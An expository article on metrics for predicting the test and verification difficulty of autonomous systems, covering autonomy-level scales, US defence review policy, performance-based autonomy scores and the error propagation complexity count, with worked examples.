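# Metrics for predicting how hard autonomous systems are to test and verify

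## What testing an autonomous system involves and what "hard to test" means

Engineers use metrics of test difficulty to estimate, from a machine's design or the job it will do, how hard it will be to show that the machine performs well and is safe. These metrics matter most for autonomous systems, which choose their own actions, such as self-driving cars, uncrewed aircraft and submarines, and delivery robots. Estimates are most useful early, because developers have usually settled the design and promised a date by the time testing begins. Researchers have proposed several metrics. One is the level of autonomy, which ranks how much the machine decides without a person. Others count the paths along which an error can spread inside the machine, the combinations of conditions it may meet outside, the ways it can fail, or the openings an attacker could use. Still others concern how precisely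 people can specify what the machine should do and check whether it did it.

### The vocabulary

Engineers don't agree on a definition of autonomy. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, a paper on US military procurement, start from the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), Colonel John Boyd's account of how people handle complex tasks. They define an autonomous system as one that runs a nontrivial OODA loop of its own. It collects sensor data, maintains a model of its surroundings and its own state, works out possible courses of action and picks one without direct human instruction. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, add that the surroundings must be complex and unpredictable. A robot in an assembly plant may work all day without help, but they class it as automated rather than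 autonomous because its owners control everything it meets and can predict its decisions.

One example of an autonomous system is a knee-high, six-wheeled delivery robot that carries groceries along city pavements with nobody steering. Its cameras detect a pushchair (observe). Its software places the pushchair on a map and estimates where it is heading (orient), compares waiting with driving round it (decide), and turns the wheels (act).

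A test is an event that produces data, such as driving a robot at a dummy pedestrian while instruments record its speed and braking. Evaluation is the judgement people make from the data, for instance that the brakes are good enough for dry weather but not yet for rain. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines verification as assessing how well a system meets a specified requirement. Validation means assessing whether it meets the operational need of whoever ordered it, in the most realistic environment achievable. A delivery robot that stops for every bird may satisfy a requirement to stop for obstacles but deliver too late to be useful, so it passes verification and fails validation. Verification doesn't always require a test, because engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a design, or a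 simplified model of it, meets a requirement.

The usual abbreviation for this work is TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), and "test" in "hard to test" generally means all four. The definitions are not quite settled. NIST, the US standards institute, has invited comment on how to define the four terms in a draft framework for AI systems.

Tate and Sparrow use a car tyre to explain the idea of a state space, the set of all combinations of the conditions that matter. Someone who tested a new tyre only on straight, dry, smooth asphalt would learn too little about it, because drivers also meet curves, ice, rough surfaces and heat. For the robot, the conditions include weather, light, kerb heights, crowds and dogs, as well as internal conditions such as a low battery or a smeared lens. Each added condition multiplies the number of combinations, so nobody can test them all. Tyre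 engineers don't need to, because physics lets them infer what happens between the combinations they test. Tate and Sparrow believe that autonomy software has no comparable theory, so testers who sample a few combinations cannot safely assume that the robot behaves sensibly between them.

Developers can reduce what they have to test by declaring an operational design domain, the car industry's term for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. The robot's might be the pavements of one district, by day, without snow, at no more than 6 km/h. Leahy and colleagues would like to extend the term from roads, which are fairly orderly, to places such as people's homes. A narrow domain removes many conditions from the test list, but developers must then also test whether the robot recognises that snow has begun to fall and responds safely.

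The evidence from this work can go into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system has some stated property. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The top claim might be that a robot does not injure pedestrians. Narrower claims support it, such as that the robot detects pedestrians, brakes in time, and stops if a camera fails. Developers support each of these with test results, proofs or simulations, and answer the objections they can foresee. Reviewers can also count the parts of such an argument, which is why one of the proposed metrics starts from it.

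### The work the operator used to do

According to the Department of Defense, autonomy removes the human operator from continuous control and moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

Tate and Sparrow use the certification of an army rifle to show how much testing a human operator makes unnecessary. The certifiers check that the rifle will not explode in the soldier's face, will not burn the soldier in normal use and will fire only where the soldier aims it. They do not assess whether someone might fire it at friendly troops, because the army handles that risk by screening and training soldiers. If the weapon chooses its own targets, not firing at friendly troops becomes a design requirement, and someone has to produce evidence that the system meets it.

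A human courier on the pavement waits behind a toddler, goes round wet cement and does not push through a funeral party. The employer never wrote down or tested these rules, because anyone fit for the job already knew them. For a delivery robot, engineers must write down each rule and devise a test for it with a definite pass and fail. Leahy and colleagues observe that people expect human decision-makers to do what is "reasonable", and that reasonableness is very hard to turn into a set of requirements. In a Department of Defense example, systems engineers try to specify that a robot arm should avoid objects while it grasps a tool. Forbidding contact with all objects would also forbid the grasp, while a list of objects to avoid would leave out things that later turn up in the workspace.

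It is also harder to show that a system will never do something than to show that it can. A marksman proves that he can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by hitting it, but running a machine without incident, for however long, doesn't prove that it will never hit a bystander. In practice, Tate and Sparrow say, regulators ask for reasonable confidence rather than proof. But that confidence must cover catastrophic risks that nobody has identified yet.

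Testing an autonomous system is also hard to plan. The maker of a delivery robot cannot calculate beforehand how a given algorithm, trained on given data, will behave on a given street, so the team has to build, try, diagnose and redesign without knowing how many rounds it will need. A bridge engineer, by contrast, knows before construction roughly what load the bridge will carry, and inspectors need only confirm that the builders followed the design.

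### Four meanings of "hard to test"

People who call a system hard to test may have any of four quantities in mind.

"Hard to test" can mean that testing takes many hours of work from engineers, test crews and reviewers, and a lot of money for equipment. *Measuring Complexity for System Safety Assurance* (Sheard, 2017) uses this sense and presents a metric that estimates the resources needed to review a safety case. The phrase can also mean that a system takes a long time to get approved. That time depends on staffing, the season, and the availability of test sites and committees. US policy on autonomous weapons, for example, requires senior defence officials to review a system before formal development and again before fielding.

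"Hard" can also mean that testing requires many trials. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a vehicle have fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. To check this statistically on real roads, the developer would have to run an unverified vehicle for a very long time. Finally, "hard" can refer to how much uncertainty remains when the money or time runs out. Tate and Sparrow hold that nobody yet knows a general way to determine how much testing an autonomous system needs, or whether the testing done so far is enough. If so, some uncertainty will remain on almost every project, and the amount will vary between projects.

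The four can give different answers. Suppose a company builds two robots, one that drives on pavements and one that carries medicines along hospital corridors. A small team tests the pavement robot mostly in simulation, but the city council will not vote until it has seen the robot drive through a winter. Each run of the hospital robot takes a member of staff two hours to set up, accompany and write up, but the hospital's committee decides quickly. Neither robot has a serious failure in any trial.

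| | Pavement robot | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 4,000 person-hours | 12,000 person-hours |
| Calendar time to approval | 14 months | 5 months |
| Trials | 200,000 simulated, 300 live | 6,000 live |
| Upper limit on the chance of a serious failure per trip, from live trials only | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 2,000 |

The last row uses a standard approximation: after *n* independent and representative trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The hospital robot is three times as hard to test if difficulty is measured by labour, but the pavement robot is harder by calendar time and number of trials. The pavement robot's tests also leave more uncertainty, despite including over thirty times as many trials. That last comparison depends on how far the council trusts the simulator. If it counted simulated runs as equal to live ones,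 the pavement robot's limit would fall to about 1 in 67,000, which is lower than the hospital robot's.

So no metric can predict "difficulty" in general. A count of connections inside the robot might track the labour of reviewing it, but no measure of the design would reveal that the council wants to wait for winter. Sheard made a similar point about complexity in a Software Engineering Institute podcast, saying that "How big am I?" has more than one answer, of which her weight is only one, and that every measurement simplifies. The four quantities also trade off against each other, since a team can always reduce the effort of testing by stopping early and accepting more doubt. A usable claim about difficulty therefore holds something fixed. It might give the effort needed to reach a stated confidence, or the uncertainty that remains after a stated budget is spent.

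### What makes a metric a predictor

Engineers can measure a design in hundreds of ways. In her doctoral research, Sheard asked which measures of complexity matter to the outcome of a development project, and how to tell. She later sensibly advised using a measure that relates directly to the property of interest. But a measure can look relevant and still predict nothing, so it is reasonable to impose four requirements.

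The metric must be available early enough in design to help people plan the testing. The number of faults that testers found is an excellent guide to how hard the testing was, but it comes too late for planning. Measuring early is difficult for autonomous systems because, as Tate and Sparrow point out, developers discover by experiment how people and machine will share the work, so a metric calculated from the first drawings may describe a robot that nobody builds.

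A metric must give the same result no matter who applies it. If two engineers list the weather the delivery robot may meet, one might write "rain" and the other "drizzle, downpour, standing water". Neither is wrong, but their totals differ, and a budget can't be based on a total that depends on who counted. The remedy is to write down a counting rule and have several people apply it separately to the same design.

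A metric must correlate with difficulty in systems it was not fitted to. With a dozen finished projects and thirty candidate measures, a few measures will match past costs by luck. A fair test fixes the formula first, then applies it to projects that were not used to choose it. This is difficult because, as Tate and Sparrow note, the field has little historical data on which to base estimates.

Finally, it must add something to size alone. A bigger system has more parts, more connections, more ways to fail and more paperwork, and it costs more to test. Almost any count will therefore rise with test cost, including a count of the screws. One way to check is to fit a formula such as

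log(effort) = *a* + *b* · log(size) + *c* · (metric)

on some projects and compare its errors on other projects with those of the same formula without the last term. If the errors do not shrink, the metric is an expensive way of measuring size.

Beyond the shortage of data, Tate and Sparrow describe test plans for autonomous systems as fundamentally unpredictable in duration and scope. This is probably an overstatement; if it were entirely true, looking for predictors would be pointless. It may be impossible to predict how many rounds of redesign a particular robot will need, even though robots of a certain kind need more on average. A planner can still make good use of a rough ranking and a range that reflects the uncertainty.

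### Who uses the predictions

Programme managers need metrics for test difficulty because they must estimate at least a rough cost and schedule for each option before choosing one. The standard estimating methods assume a known list of tasks in a known order. Tate and Sparrow conclude that such estimates will "always underestimate" the time and resources that autonomous systems need. They base this on how the methods work and give no figures from completed programmes, so "always" is too strong, but underestimation is plausible.

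Designers can use the same predictions to choose a design that is easier to test while the system is still easy to change. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Impact of Complexity in Software Models* argues that some complexity is intrinsic to what a system must do, but that removing the avoidable complexity would lower certification costs. One way to save is to isolate safety-critical code from the rest, as the Department of Defense recommends. If the software that unlocks the robot's grocery compartment cannot affect the brakes, a change to the lock needs only a limited test.

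Regulators want to know which projects need extra scrutiny and which they should perhaps not approve at all. *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance* (Sheard, Konrad and colleagues, 2017) sought to help the US Federal Aviation Administration identify aircraft electronics too complex to be assured as safe. Its measure counts the ways an error can pass from one element to another. Each way needs its own argument in the safety case, so the number of arguments should rise linearly with certification effort, according to the paper's summary. US policy on autonomous weapons instead bases senior review on a category, which covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

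## Level of autonomy as a predictor, and why it may mislead

The US category for autonomous weapons is a crude example of a level of autonomy. Level of autonomy is the most familiar of the proposed predictors and the easiest to obtain, because a designer can often assign it from a one-page description of the product. The idea is that the more a machine does by itself, the more its makers have to prove.

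### How the scales work

Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, traces the ten-level scales to 1978 work by Thomas Sheridan and colleagues on remotely operated undersea machines. In the version engineers usually quote, a person does everything at level 1. The computer lists the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3, and recommends one at level 4. It acts at level 5 if the person approves, and at level 6 unless the person vetoes within a set time. From level 7 up, it acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports on request at level 8, reports if it decides to at level 9, and ignores the person at level 10.

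Some of these steps matter more to a tester than others. Going from level 6 to level 7 removes the person's last chance to stop a mistake, so the tester needs much stronger evidence that the machine makes few mistakes. Level 8 differs from level 7 only in when the machine reports.

The best-known autonomy scale for cars is J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. Its six levels depend on who drives and who takes over when something goes wrong.

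| SAE level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects mistakes at once |
| 3 | Drives, in stated conditions | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives, in stated conditions, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
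| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

The level of autonomy leaves out much of what testers care about. A shuttle that follows one route round a university campus and a taxi that covers a whole city can both be at level 4, although the taxi's operational design domain is far larger. Gyagenda and Roth (2023), in *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, add that manufacturers assign the level by human involvement, so a good driving system and a poor one can have the same level.

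Researchers have since proposed levels for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing software or booking a trip. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats the level as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and operating environment, so an agent that can do very little might run at the highest level, with the user only observing.

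Military testers often use three broader categories. In the Department of Defense's terms, a human is "in the loop" when the system recommends and a person approves or rejects. A human "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when necessary. With the human "out of the loop", the system runs without oversight.

### The case for levels

Levels make most sense as a predictor when the task and the surroundings stay the same. For example, if a car on a given stretch of motorway controls its speed while the driver steers, the developer must show that the speed control works. If the car also steers, the developer must show that the steering works too. The developer needs more evidence if the car also has to watch for hazards, and more again if it has to cope with its own breakdowns. On this account, each level requires all the evidence needed for the level below it, so a higher level can't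 be easier to test.

Human supervision also lowers the reliability that each function needs. Suppose the target is at most one crash per million kilometres, and every uncorrected steering error causes a crash. By the 3/*n* approximation, a developer whose car has no supervisor needs about 3 million kilometres without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the car meets the target. If a driver catches 99 errors in every 100, the car may make one error per 10,000 kilometres, and about 30,000 kilometres without an error is enough. This reduces the test distance a hundredfold, but only if drivers catch 99 per cent of errors, and somebody has to show that too.

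A planner can determine a system's level of autonomy before anyone has written its software, which is an advantage over most measures, but two planners may not agree on the level. Gyagenda and Roth describe a comparison in which researchers applied ten autonomy frameworks to six unmanned aircraft. Only four of the frameworks could classify all six aircraft, and only one did so without ambiguity. Even that one did not distinguish between an aircraft that could work unsupervised, one that needed supervision, and one that a person flew by remote control. The SAE levels cover a single activity and are probably more consistent, but a scale meant for every kind of machine may not give repeatable results.

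### Autonomy as a trigger for review

The US government uses autonomy to decide which weapons deserve extra scrutiny. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) separates autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons go through two senior reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon at both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. Some weapons meet specific exemptions and don't need these reviews, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

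This rule is weaker evidence than it seems that autonomy level predicts test effort. The directive also requires rigorous and realistic testing for semi-autonomous weapons, so the category mainly changes who has to approve the weapon. After fielding, the amount of retesting depends on the weapon's operating states. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system. A threshold based on autonomy can also make sense even if autonomy is a poor predictor of test effort, because officials may want to examine any weapon that picks its own targets, however simple it is.

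The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing praises the directive for avoiding numerical metrics. It cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers can design a product to fall just below a numerical limit. The directive instead names an action, selecting and engaging a target. The department made only minor changes when it revised the 2012 text in 2023.

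But a threshold in words also requires agreement on what the words mean, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to a lack of agreement on "autonomous weapons". Outsiders also cannot check how the rule has worked, because there is no public record for comparing weapons that triggered a review with those that did not. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual systems. The wording may also change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to the Bloomberg story in Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

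### The Defense Science Board's objections

The best-known criticism of autonomy levels is in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The report recommended that the Department of Defense abandon them. The board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and concluded that they were "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

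The task force thought that most of these efforts relied on popular versions of Sheridan's early work and misinterpreted it. By its account, Sheridan wanted a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine are interacting at any given time during a mission. In the task force's view, readers wrongly took him to mean that autonomy is handing a complete task to a computer, and that a vehicle operates at a single level. They also wrongly assumed that the levels were discrete and represented "scaffolds of increasing difficulty".

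The task force also argued that the studies ignored research on how missions work. A mission involves changing functions, often several at once, and the person and computer may divide each one differently. A drone might hold its course without help while its operator decides where to point the camera, which puts it at two levels of autonomy at once. The division may change during landing. The task force therefore described autonomy as a continuum and as a property of the person and machine together.

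In its view, planning by levels led the armed services to draw up roadmaps of functions that the computer should acquire, when they should have asked which combination of people and machines would do the job. The resulting designs were brittle, needed extra staff to fill the gaps and adapted badly to new missions.

The Defense Science Board was criticising development roadmaps and did not examine whether levels of autonomy predict test effort. The point that Sheridan meant the levels as a vocabulary does not apply to that question, because a scale can predict something its author never had in mind.

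The point about changing allocation still holds. The Department of Defense gives the example of a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads but pulls over when it detects a construction crew. A remote operator then steers it past the roadworks, and it resumes driving itself. A planner who records only the vehicle's highest level of autonomy will overlook the operator, while an average of the two levels describes an arrangement that never occurs. Testers have to cover both modes, the switches between them, and cases where the operator should step in but doesn't. A system that can have a human in, on or out of the loop has six possible switches between modes.

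The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with a record of which functions people perform and which computers perform, for each rank of user and each phase of the mission. Designers would also record the trade-offs they had made, such as the one between precise results in situations they understand and resilience in others. That record would help a test planner, because a system tuned for expected situations can pass every routine test and still fail in an unusual situation. Somebody would still have to turn the record into a numerical estimate of testing effort.

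The task force also could not have checked autonomy levels against past test costs. It reported that the autonomous systems then in the field had bypassed formal testing because commanders in Iraq-era conflicts needed them urgently.

### An airbag and a car that hands back control

An airbag controller is much easier to test than its level of autonomy suggests. It uses deceleration measurements to decide within a few hundredths of a second whether the car is crashing, and fires the bag if it is. Nobody approves the decision or has time to veto it, so the controller belongs near the top of Sheridan's scale. Yet it makes only one kind of decision, from a handful of signals. Engineers can reproduce crashes with dummies on a test sled and drive over kerbs and potholes to check that the bag stays folded. The work is demanding because a wrong decision can kill, but the team knows in advance roughly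 what it involves.

A car at SAE level 3 drives itself on the motorway and asks the driver to take over when it meets something it can't handle. It ranks lower on a scale of autonomy than a car that never needs a driver, but its developers must test both the driving and how people respond to the request. Drivers may be watching the road, reading a message or nearly asleep when the request comes, and some will grab the wheel and swerve.

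To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 driver in 100 fails to take over in time, the developer must test about 300 drivers and see no failures. Testing the same 30 people ten times each is a poor substitute, because someone who has been surprised once will expect it to happen again. The developer may need more groups of drivers to test night driving or shorter warnings. Simulating millions of kilometres of traffic won't show how often drivers fail to take over in time unless the developer has a trustworthy model of how drivers behave.

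One can object that an airbag controller isn't autonomous and so isn't relevant to the debate. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) calls a system "automated" if it follows prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. Its definition of autonomy, like Tate and Sparrow's, requires the system to choose among courses of action.

The objection is fair, but it undermines much of the case for levels. If the airbag is easy to test because it has few choices, then the range of choices matters, and a scale of human involvement doesn't measure that. Levels may also mislead for systems that are autonomous by the stricter definition. A level 4 campus shuttle chooses its speed, waits for pedestrians and plans its way round a parked van, but on one slow route it may still be easier to test than a level 3 car that travels every motorway in the country.

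### Why difficulty may peak in the middle

The level 3 car breaks an assumption in the case for levels, which was that nothing leaves the list of things to verify as the machine takes over. Evidence about the driver does leave the list once there is no driver. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what follows. Suppose a task has ten functions, of which the machine does *k* and a person does the rest. Let *v* be the effort of verifying one machine function, and *h* the effort of testing one pairing of a machine function with a human one, such as automatic steering with a person watching for hazards. Then

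effort = *v* · *k* + *h* · *k* · (10 − *k*)

The second term is zero when either party does everything, and largest when they split the work evenly. With *v* = 4 and *h* = 1, the effort rises to 49 when the machine does seven of the ten functions, then falls to 40 when it does all ten.

Automating the last function adds *v* and removes nine pairings, so the effort falls at that step only if *v* is less than 9*h*. That may not hold for cars, because the last function to be automated is coping when everything else has gone wrong, which could take far more effort to verify than lane keeping. A level 4 car needs no tests of drivers taking over, but its developers must show that it can always bring itself to a safe stop. A peak in effort at the middle levels is therefore plausible for some products but doubtful for others, and only test records from similar products at different levels could settle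 the question.

Gyagenda and Roth lean towards seeing shared control as the harder case. They argue that allowing for human intervention adds uncertainty, increases the number of possible control designs, and makes it difficult to tell how the vehicle would have performed alone. They conclude that full autonomy is necessary. This goes too far, because removing the driver eliminates the uncertainty about the driver but also loses whatever the driver was doing to prevent accidents.

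The Department of Defense's guidebook gives a clearer example from missile defence. Having a person review each decision may not be an effective safeguard, because there may be too little time to respond. Operators may also trust the system blindly, or refuse to trust it. A test that only confirms that an operator is present would miss these problems. Such arrangements may become more common in the US military. Its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisages AI that initiates actions while people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

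### Measuring autonomy from performance or behaviour

Some researchers have tried to replace the assigned level with a measurement, such as how often a person has to step in. Pittman describes a 2021 proposal by Meakin that takes the number of changes in the surroundings, subtracts the number of interactions with a supervisor and divides the result by the number of changes. If a robot meets 1,000 changes and its supervisor steps in 50 times, it scores 0.95. Every intervention counts equally, so rescuing the robot from a kerb lowers the score as much as stopping it from hitting a child.

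California's Department of Motor Vehicles uses a similar measure for self-driving cars, the rate at which the automated system disengages. Gyagenda and Roth object that this rate ignores how difficult the surroundings were and how well the car drove. A company can also lower its rate by choosing easy routes, quiet hours and good weather, so the measure is a clear case of Goodhart's law.

Their own framework starts from the capabilities that a task requires. For driving they list seven, including position control, object detection and local path planning. Each capability gets two scores. Reliability is the largest permitted variance of the error divided by the actual variance, and responsiveness is the longest permitted response time divided by the actual one. Either score drops to zero if the system misses the requirement. The "degree of autonomy" combines them:

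degree = *n*² / Σ [1 / (reliability × responsiveness)]

The sum runs over all *n* capabilities. A car that only just meets all seven requirements scores 7, and better performance raises the score without limit.

Gyagenda and Roth work through the calculation for two invented vehicles. On motorways the sideways error must stay within 0.57 metres, and Vehicle A keeps it within 0.30. The ratio of the variances is (0.57/0.30)², or about 3.6. Vehicle A also updates its position 200 times a second where the requirement is 150, which gives a responsiveness of 1.33. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 4.8. Over all seven capabilities, Vehicle A scores 27.5 on motorways and Vehicle B scores 23.5. Vehicle B also scores 19.2 in built-up areas, but Vehicle A doesn't qualify for them, partly because its error along the road can reach 1.00 metre where the limit is 0.29. Vehicle A therefore gets level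 2 on the framework's scale of 0 to 4, while Vehicle B gets level 4.

This score repairs one fault of the SAE levels, since it separates good performers from poor ones and is tied to a place. But as a predictor of test difficulty, it has two new faults. It depends on measured errors and response times, which engineers get by testing, so it comes too late to help plan the tests. It may also be higher for the vehicle that is easier to test. Both vehicles must detect at least 95 per cent of objects, and Vehicle A detects 98 per cent while Vehicle B detects 96. To have an even chance of demonstrating at 95 per cent confidence that the requirement is met, testers would need somewhat over a hundred independent trials for Vehicle A and well over a thousand for Vehicle B. Vehicle A has the higher degree of autonomy on motorways, yet it is easier to test because it exceeds the requirement by a wider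 margin.

A planner could still use half of the framework, the list of required capabilities and the limits on each, because both are available before the vehicle exists. A long list with tight limits probably means more testing. But the list and limits describe the task, and they would be the same for a car with a human supervisor.

Pittman instead infers the level from a system's observed behavior. An observer records the system's actions as a string of symbols and compares it with the string for a human doing the same thing, using edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other. If a person brakes, turns left and accelerates, and the machine brakes, waits, turns left and accelerates, the distance is one. Pittman treats a greater distance as a sign of more autonomy and converts the score to a minimum level from 1 to 5.

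The proposal is theoretical and untested on real systems, and its central assumption is doubtful. A self-driving car that copied a careful driver perfectly would score zero, while a remote-controlled car with a drunk operator might score high. Pittman acknowledges that the method depends on good sensor data, that an adversary could mislead it, and that it works only for actions with a recorded human equivalent. It could perhaps help someone identify an unfamiliar machine in the field, which is closer to its purpose, but it can't help a developer estimate the cost of testing a machine before building it.

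### Comparing products of the same kind

Defenders of levels can accept most of these objections and reply that levels were never meant to compare an airbag with a car. Pittman's survey cites Antsaklis (2020), who considers levels vital for comparing systems, but also Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), who consider discrete levels meaningless at best. The defence is most convincing for products that do the same job in the same places. If a manufacturer sells one motorway system at level 2 and plans another at level 3, the roads, speeds and traffic stay much the same. The test planner can then infer from the change of level that the team must test whether drivers can take over after looking away, rather than whether they keep watching the road.

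The level of autonomy can be treated as a label for a kind of test programme, and the labels need not run from easy to hard. An analyst can therefore give each level its own constant in the formula for effort, instead of multiplying the level number by a single coefficient. The analyst could then detect a peak in effort at level 3, if there is one. However, estimating constants for six levels requires far more finished projects than estimating one coefficient, and a dozen projects would supply only two for each level. A manufacturer comparing two levels of its own product needs fewer projects and already has the records for the first level.

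## Counting the ways errors can spread inside a system

Level of autonomy describes how a machine divides work with people, and two machines with very different internal structures can share a level. Some researchers focus on internal structure instead, because they hold that assurance is hard mainly because the parts of a system affect one another. On this view, engineers who have checked every part separately may still have most of the work left.

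The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known version of this view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of disasters in nuclear power, chemicals and other industries. A system has "interactive complexity" when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a delivery robot, a heater that clears frost from the camera might draw so much current that the positioning unit restarts, although no drawing shows a link between them. A system has "tight coupling" when one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. An aircraft in flight is tightly coupled because it cannot stop and wait, as the robot usually can. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful their operators are.

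Perrow rated industries by judgement and gave no formula. Sammarco, writing for mining and other industries, tried to supply one for computerised systems. He modelled a system's requirements as a graph and calculated 15 measures of its structure. Five of them correlated with how predictable, observable and usable the system was, and all three qualities declined as complexity rose. But the threshold for counting a correlation was only 0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. Sammarco's outcomes also provide little direct evidence of how long testing takes.

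### From the size of the system to the size of the argument

The most fully developed metric of this kind is error propagation complexity, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University created for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA wanted a number, even a provisional one, above which it could presume that an aircraft's electronics were too complex to assure as safe.

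Sheard and colleagues began with measures of size, such as lines of code and the number of elements in the design, but could not establish a clear link between these and safety. They also listed 35 candidate measures from software engineering, complexity science and other fields. Sheard and Miller discussed the project in *Reducing Complexity in Software & Systems* while it was under way, and Sheard then expected to compare the candidates with data to see which ones predicted safety problems. The final report describes no such comparison. The group chose its metric by reasoning about the work certification reviewers do.

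Reviewers receive an aircraft's design, test plan and test results, and must decide whether the evidence supports the manufacturer's claims and whether anyone has overlooked a hazard. The group therefore decided to measure the size of the safety case, which should determine how long the review takes. Nobody knows that size until the aircraft is finished, so the group needed something that engineers could count in an early design and that would grow with the safety case.

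The group chose to count the ways an error can pass from one component to another, because reviewers must check that each one is harmless. Sheard explained in a 2017 presentation that the group assumed the existing process for assuring individual components would continue. The open question was what happens when an error leaves one component and enters the next.

Other engineers share the premise. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, writes in *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* that safety arises from the interactions between components and is not a property of the components themselves. In *Complexity Awareness as a First Class Citizen*, Elks (2024) wants designers of safety-critical control systems to understand and manage complexity during design, rather than treat it as an obstacle at certification.

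### The formula

To calculate error propagation complexity, an engineer needs a diagram of the system and an error model, which lists the types of failure that can escape from each component. Sheard and colleagues call these types "failure conditions". A propagation point is any place where a failure can get out, such as an output port or a connector. The fan-out of a point is the number of other components that a failure leaving it can reach directly. A mode is a phase of operation, such as take-off or landing, in which the system behaves differently. The formula is

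error propagation complexity = Σ over modes Σ over components Σ over propagation points (failure types × fan-out)

Suppose a wheel-speed sensor on the delivery robot can send a wrong reading or no reading, and both the brake controller and the navigation software use its output. The sensor contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the total. If the robot has three modes and the sensor works the same way in each, it contributes 4 × 3 = 12.

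The formula counts only single steps from one component to the next, which keeps the total manageable. For example, a system might have ten stages of processing with two components in each, where every component feeds both components in the next stage and can emit one type of failure. This system has 36 single steps but 1,024 routes from the first stage to the last. Reviewers can avoid examining each route if they can establish what every component does with every error it receives, because any error a component passes on is already in the count.

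Another advantage of this count is that it depends on how the parts connect as well as how many there are. Twenty components in a chain, each with one type of failure, give a count of 19. If each of the same twenty components can pass its failure to all the others, the count is 380.

### From a small motor to an aircraft

Sheard's presentation works through a small system in which a stepper motor, a motor that turns in fixed increments, helps control an engine's thrust. The system has one mode, and each component has a single propagation point with a fan-out of one, so the calculation reduces to adding up failure types.

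| Source of the error | Where it goes | Failure types × fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Motor system | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Controller | Data bus | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Data bus | Actuator | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Actuator | Motor | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Motor | Environment | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| **Total** | | **16** |

The analyst lists the bus in the table as a component because it can corrupt the messages it carries between the other components. The analyst also includes the environment so that the total counts errors that enter from outside.

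Sheard and colleagues analysed two designs for the motor. The original scores 17 and a redesign scores 16, a difference of about 6 per cent, yet they estimate that the original needs 100 to 200 per cent more effort to review. The redesign uses a hypothetical piece of hardware that removes one especially awkward type of failure. In the original, engineers must place extra requirements on the components in between and argue that each one meets them. The formula gives that failure the same weight as any other. The group thought the example might be untypical and left the formula unchanged to keep it simple.

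This is a poor result, because the motor is the only system with timed reviews. The timings show a smaller gap than the estimate. One author read each safety case twice, taking 9.4 and 11.0 minutes for the original and 5.7 and 7.5 minutes for the redesign, so the original took about 55 per cent longer on average. The original's safety case has 1,169 words and the redesign's has 468. By any of these measures, the count missed most of the difference between the two designs.

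The next example, an aircraft's wheel brakes, has 20 components and scores 34 in the mode that the group analysed. The processor and its four software partitions contribute 12. Two command units add 8, mostly because one output from each goes to three places. The wheel adds nothing because no component comes after it. An alternative design scores 30. The group suspected that the brake design was incomplete, because its error model gave most components only one or two types of failure.

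The largest example is a hypothetical aircraft from a NASA report, with 28 components at the top level. It scores 203, counting only the flight mode. The aircraft has 40 per cent more components than the brake system but six times the score, so error propagation complexity depends on more than the number of parts. This doesn't show that the extra information is useful. The NASA design contained little detail about most components, and some of the difference may come from how the analysts filled the gaps.

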